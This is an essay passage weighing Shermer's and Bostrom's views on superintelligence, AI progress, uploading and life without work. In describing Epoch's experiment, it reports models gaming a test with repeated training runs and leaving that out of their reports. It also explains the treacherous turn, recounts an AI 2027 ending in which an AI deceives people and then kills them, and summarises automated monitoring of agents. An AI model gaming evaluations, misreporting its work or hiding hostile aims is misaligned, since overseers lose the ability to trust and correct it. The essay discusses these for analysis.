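Pinker returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026, after Scott Alexander, the blogger who reviewed *Deep Utopia*, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepted that AI has real dangers but thought doomerism might be counterproductive. He also argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. Every intelligent system solves some problems better than others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he doesn't need a theory of unlimited intelligence. Each generation of models has been more capable than the last across many different skills, and he sees no reason why improvement should stop just short of the human level. This seems sufficient to answer the claim that "superintelligence"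 is a confused idea. It doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments, which supports Shermer's remaining reasons, which are about time.

### Would there be time to react?

In his 2017 Scientific American column, Shermer based his argument on AI having developed more slowly than forecasters expected. By 2024 he argued instead that even Kurzweil's accelerating progress has left enough time for ethical debate and "appropriate checks and balances", and that technology has never produced a utopia or a dystopia. He says that if an AI began to develop an unexpected motive, people would have time to reprogram it.

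Torres replies that AI differs from cars because a car cannot design a better car. An AI that improved its own design could then improve it again, and faster. Torres also calculates that if a doctorate takes a person a little over eight years, a simulated brain could finish one in less than five minutes. This is correct for a brain running a million times faster than ours, the speed Yudkowsky imagines. But a doctoral student in biology has to wait for cells to grow, and thinking faster would not make them grow faster. Torres admits that nobody knows how likely such a runaway process is. The recent evidence on the pace of AI is a separate matter, because Shermer's argument has a gap even if progress is slow.

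The gap concerns what Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its makers once it is strong. Shermer describes this as a turn "toward the dark side" and says we will see warning signs in time to intervene. But the AI in Bostrom's scenario behaves well so that people will see no warning signs. More time would help only if people used it to look for something other than good behaviour.

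*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, shows what this might look like. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with it as an example of the forecasts he doubts. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It gives them cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a soaring stock market, and in 2030 it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Even if this is unlikely, it poses a difficulty for Shermer, because until the last few months the people in the story would have had good reason to think protopia was working.

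Shermer's general argument against such stories is still the chain of events from his Scientific American column, which he took from the engineer Alan Winfield. The chain has five steps. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. If each step has a 90% chance, the total is 59%. So the length of the chain proves little without the probabilities, and even a 3% chance of everyone dying would be alarming. Alexander's published estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI range from one in five to one in three. In their November episode, Shermer and Pinker discussed where such precise-sounding odds come from, which is a fair question about any of these figures, including the low ones.

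### Copying the living and resurrecting the dead

Shermer is equally sceptical about utopia. He gives his numbers for uploading minds in a passage from *Heavens on Earth* that Skeptic printed with the interview's topics. A brain has about 85 billion neurons with roughly a thousand connections each, which he rounds up to 100 trillion connections. To avoid the charge of elitism, he would resurrect everyone who has ever lived, which he puts at 108 billion people.

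Multiplying the two gives about 10²⁵ connections. At one byte per connection, one person's connections would fill a hundred ordinary one-terabyte drives, and those of all 108 billion people would fill about eleven trillion. That is more than a thousand drives for every person now alive, which is a lot of hardware but not impossible. One byte is probably too little, though. Shermer notes that each neuron also contains some ten billion proteins, which affect how memories are stored. Recording every protein in every brain would raise the total to about 10³² entries.

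Shermer thinks the real figure would exceed a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, because the computer would also have to reconstruct the world each person lived in, including its weather, wars, recessions and chance meetings. He gives no calculation, and a rough one suggests that his figure is far too high. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so a list of every atom's position in every second would have around 4 × 10⁹⁷ entries. Recording the positions more often would add a few dozen zeros to that number, far short of the 10¹⁰⁰ zeros in a googolplex. Shermer also says that even a googol of googolplexes would not suffice. But the imaginary computer he is arguing against, which the physicist Frank Tipler places in the far future, would have a number of bits far larger than that, a 1 followed by 10¹²³ zeros.

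His better objection is that the information is gone. Suppose someone wanted to bring back a farmer who died in Roman Egypt and left no writing. His brain decayed long ago, and no record survives of how its cells were connected. A big enough computer could in principle build every possible brain. Even if each of the 10¹⁴ connections could only be present or absent, there would be more than 10 to the power of 30 trillion different brains, and Tipler's machine would have room for them all. One would match the farmer's, but the operator could not tell which. More computing power would not help, because the operator lacks evidence about the farmer.

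Copying a living person is a different problem from resurrecting a dead one, because the brain is available to scan. Nobody needs to reconstruct her childhood, since its effects have either left traces in her or disappeared. Shermer argues that memories change each time people recall them, so there is no "true" memory to preserve. That matters for a resurrection, where somebody has to choose which moment of a life to restore, but a scan would copy the memories as they are that day, and people already live with altered memories. Shermer's point that thought depends on the rest of the body is more serious, and an upload might need a robotic or simulated body to think normally. It would also remain uncertain whether the copy was conscious or was the same person. These difficulties have little to do with resurrecting the 108 billion people who have died, which Bostrom's solved world does not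 require.

### Small steps need a direction

Shermer ends his essay by rejecting the precautionary principle, which requires those who doubt a grave danger to prove that it is absent. He says that nobody can prove there will be no future harm, and that trying to do so frightens people. A pause would also delay new drugs and treatments. His last words are a call to "unleash the power of artificial intelligence", which is odd because he has just recommended measured caution. He supports the call with the physicist David Deutsch's claim that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge. That is very close to Bostrom's definition of technological maturity, so the small improvements Shermer favors may lead as far as the changes Bostrom describes.

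The best argument for making small improvements one at a time is that people can undo a small mistake. Shermer only hints at this when he contrasts a "Small Step Upward" with a "Great Leap Forward", the name of Mao Zedong's plan to transform China's economy, which ended in one of the worst famines in history. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, notes that decades before Kelly, Karl Popper recommended much the same thing under the name "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill agrees that past utopias have a bad record, and many of them look dreadful to later generations.

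But MacAskill thinks that protopia gives too little guidance for the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems would come at once. One person might want to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner, another might want to slow it down until governments had learned to coordinate, and both could call their choice the next small improvement. Shermer's preference for gradual change, for example, doesn't explain why he chooses speed in his essay. MacAskill would instead aim for a society well placed to work out its direction, with little risk of catastrophe, many options still open and better ways of debating what to value. He calls this *viatopia*, and compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they decide where to go.

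Stephen Cave, who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, defends utopian thinking more directly in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026). He takes the turmoil of the twentieth century as a warning and proposes a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope. In his view, avoiding disaster is not enough, and people also need some picture of what they are trying to achieve. His publisher, the DeepMind Institute, belongs to a company that is building advanced AI and has an obvious interest in hopeful accounts of it. Even so, a protopian can hardly reject his premise that if AI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. Shermer relies on the same kind of decision when he calls the seat belt an improvement, because he has already decided that cars should kill fewer people.

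## Three questions that divide them, and the evidence

Bostrom and Shermer disagree partly about facts. They differ over how quickly AI will improve, whether wealth leaves people content, and what happens to people when nobody needs their work. Researchers have published a lot on the pace of AI since the interview. The evidence on the other two questions comes from lotteries, surveys and cash payments, all in a world that still depends on human labour.

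### Does AI advance in steps small enough to correct?

Shermer expects people to notice the faults of each new generation of AI while they can still fix them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected the last stretch to go faster than that. He wrote the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. If the AI later takes over the research and its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence, then its intelligence grows exponentially as long as recalcitrance stays the same. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly, which fits the small steps Shermer expects.

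It therefore matters how much AI research AI already does. The best-known estimate comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same data, explains that Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade how automated they were. The share led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. None of the work was fully autonomous. If a model overrated its own part, these figures would be too high, but a constant bias could not explain such a steep rise in six months.

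*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, set by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new training method. It compared the results with a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that invention or could use the internet. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% once Owen and Bye allowed for that. Fable's method brought no real improvement.

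The two findings are compatible. Much research consists of writing code, repairing equipment and running experiments, and a model can lead such work without having a good new idea. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. So AI is adding to optimisation power, but people still supply some of the most important parts. Newer models may need less human input. Epoch could not repeat the test fairly on GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably been trained on the human paper, though even they failed to match it. Epoch also tried six models, including the more recent Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

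The most striking sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted lines to the data for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

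The steep line looks like Bostrom's feedback loop, but it may instead show OpenAI working through a backlog of human ideas with computing power it had not yet used. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it produced around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The data fit this explanation quite well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test text was small.

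Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Two such capability indexes show no break matching the one in the loss data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

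Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does find an earlier acceleration, though, in three of four measures. It began around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as the others. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused that year's speedup. On this reading, a new technique gives each company one lasting increase in speed, which is more abrupt than the gradual progress Shermer describes but is not a runaway process.

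Shermer thinks speed is a problem only if it outpaces people's ability to correct mistakes, and he said people would act on warning signs. In September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI responded much as he predicted. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, and it now runs frontier training without live internet access, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*.

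Anthropic's monitoring figures are less comforting. In August, one automated system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked over 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. At this scale, correction depends mostly on automated systems checking AI.

Epoch's experiment also showed why a model's own account of its work is a poor check. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The researchers caught this by inspecting the work instead of trusting the reports. Detecting a treacherous turn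 would require the same kind of scrutiny, although an AI that was good at hiding its aims might not write them down.

Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on limits to how far the loss may fall, and cross each limit only once they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, but he too wants shared measures for pacing. If the people building these systems think they need such an agreement, Shermer can hardly assume that there will be enough time without one. He could still call the proposal an example of the checks he expects.

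A proper test would compare how long laboratories take to find and repair a serious fault with how long they take to build a more capable model, over several generations. Outsiders can't yet make that comparison. METR examined the speed-up for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. OpenAI's loss curve in 2027 will provide a simpler test, since it should flatten if the company was only clearing a backlog.

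### Bostrom on risk and delay in 2026

Bostrom does not want a long delay in developing superintelligence, which might surprise readers of his book *Superintelligence*. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* a "striking evolution" in his thinking. The paper's subtitle limits it to "mundane considerations for existing people". Those people will all die eventually unless medicine improves greatly, so they have something to lose from delay.

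His simplest model compares two lifespans. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well and kept everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone instead. Building it lengthens the average life if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *p* below about 97%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and most people who want a delay are proposing neither. Somewhat under 1% of the world's population dies each year, so by Bostrom's reckoning a year's delay helps existing people only if it lowers the risk by roughly as much. He thinks safety research could achieve that most easily near the end of development, when there is an advanced system to test. He therefore advises moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment, an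 approach described in Mindplex's headline as "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth".

The result depends heavily on which people are counted. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom included the enormous number of possible future people and concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The 2026 paper leaves those people out, so it is not evidence that he now thinks the danger is small. According to a listing for *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?*, a May 2026 interview for The Most Interesting Thing in AI, he would keep building "even at the risk of annihilation". Shermer also opposes a long pause, but his reason is that he considers annihilation very unlikely. They disagree more over a short pause just before deployment. Bostrom would want one even if nothing had visibly gone wrong, whereas Shermer trusts people to intervene when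 they see a problem.

### Does plenty satisfy?

If the hedonic treadmill and rivalry over positional goods are as strong as Shermer's questions suggest, people who become much richer should soon be about as happy as they were before. Bostrom could accept that this is true of people today, since he expects technology to change how people feel.

The most famous evidence for the treadmill comes from Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, who published *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* in 1978. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 and the comparison group at 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as talking with a friend. The accident victims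 rated their happiness at only about 3.0, so the study does not show that everyone returns to the same level, though people often cite it as proof of that.

The study was also very small. With 22 people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or more, and few life events have so large an effect. The researchers also had no measurements from before the win.

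Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini had far better data for *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, and compared winners of large prizes with players who had the same chance of winning. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would add about 0.4 standard deviations, an effect Brickman's study would probably have missed. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

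The Swedish results count against a strong version of the treadmill. They also suggest that money improves people's judgement of their lives more than their day-to-day feelings, and Bostrom's first line of defence, pleasure, concerns feelings. But lottery winners become richer than other people as well as richer than before. In a post-scarcity economy everyone would become rich together, so part of the winners' gain might disappear.

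Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to separate the two in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their possible income to be ahead.

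The survey asked an unusual group about imaginary choices, and people may not behave as they answer. Still, the result supports Shermer's doubt that growth alone could satisfy everyone. The survey also gives Bostrom some support, because respondents cared about rank most when asked about attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least when asked about holiday time. A society that gave people leisure might therefore cause less envy than one that only raised their incomes, and without jobs nobody would compete for a supervisor's praise.

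To find out whether abundance satisfies people as they are, researchers would need to make whole communities much richer, without increasing inequality within them, and follow the residents for decades. To test Bostrom's further claim, they would need a treatment that made healthy people happier for years without wearing off or impairing their judgement. If such a treatment existed, doctors could treat the hedonic treadmill, and it would no longer be an objection to utopia.

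### Do people need to be needed?

"The goal is full unemployment," Bostrom said in 2025, as Al-Sibai reports. He added that people would need other sources of self-worth and dignity, and other ways to fill their days. A sceptic would predict that many people could not find them, because hobbies and games do not replace knowing that somebody depends on you.

Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra tested something close to this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where few could take regular jobs, to one of three groups for about two months. One group did simple data collection for pay, another received the same amount without working, and the third was a control. Employment improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did. At the end, 66% of the workers were willing to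 continue for a while without pay, although they were very poor.

That is strong evidence that a job can be worth more than its wage, but weaker evidence that people need to be needed. The work also gave the refugees something to do, a timetable and a reason to go out, any of which might have helped people stuck in a camp. Bostrom could say that the study shows the harm of having no leisure culture. A further experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group useful work and another an equally absorbing activity with no practical purpose, such as a football league or a music course. If both groups did equally well, artificial purpose might be enough, but if only the useful workers benefited, Bostrom's problem would be harder to solve.

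A trial by the American nonprofit OpenResearch came closer to the life of a person who could afford to work less. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that the larger payments led people to work one to two hours less a week on average. They added more time to leisure than to any other activity. Stress and mental distress fell at first, but Sarah Miller and colleagues report in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that the improvement had faded by the second year.

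The recipients did not rush to leave their jobs. They may have valued working, but it is equally possible that nobody could safely give up a career for $12,000 a year that would stop after three years. The fading improvement is consistent with a hedonic treadmill, but it is weak evidence about life without work, because most recipients had not stopped working.

Neither experiment closely resembles a solved world. In both, the people who did not work lived in societies that still needed and respected workers. An unemployed man today may feel ashamed partly because his neighbours have jobs, and that comparison would disappear if nobody had one. But the participants also kept many duties that Bostrom's machines would take over, such as cooking, looking after their children and helping their relatives, so even those without a job had someone who needed them. In this respect the experiments may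 understate what people would lose in a solved world.

They also measured people whose desires had stayed the same. If refugees feel better when they have a job, that is evidence about human beings with their present minds and upbringing. Bostrom imagines people who could weaken their need to be useful, much as they might treat a phobia. A trial of such a treatment could show whether it made them content without work, but not whether they were right to take it.
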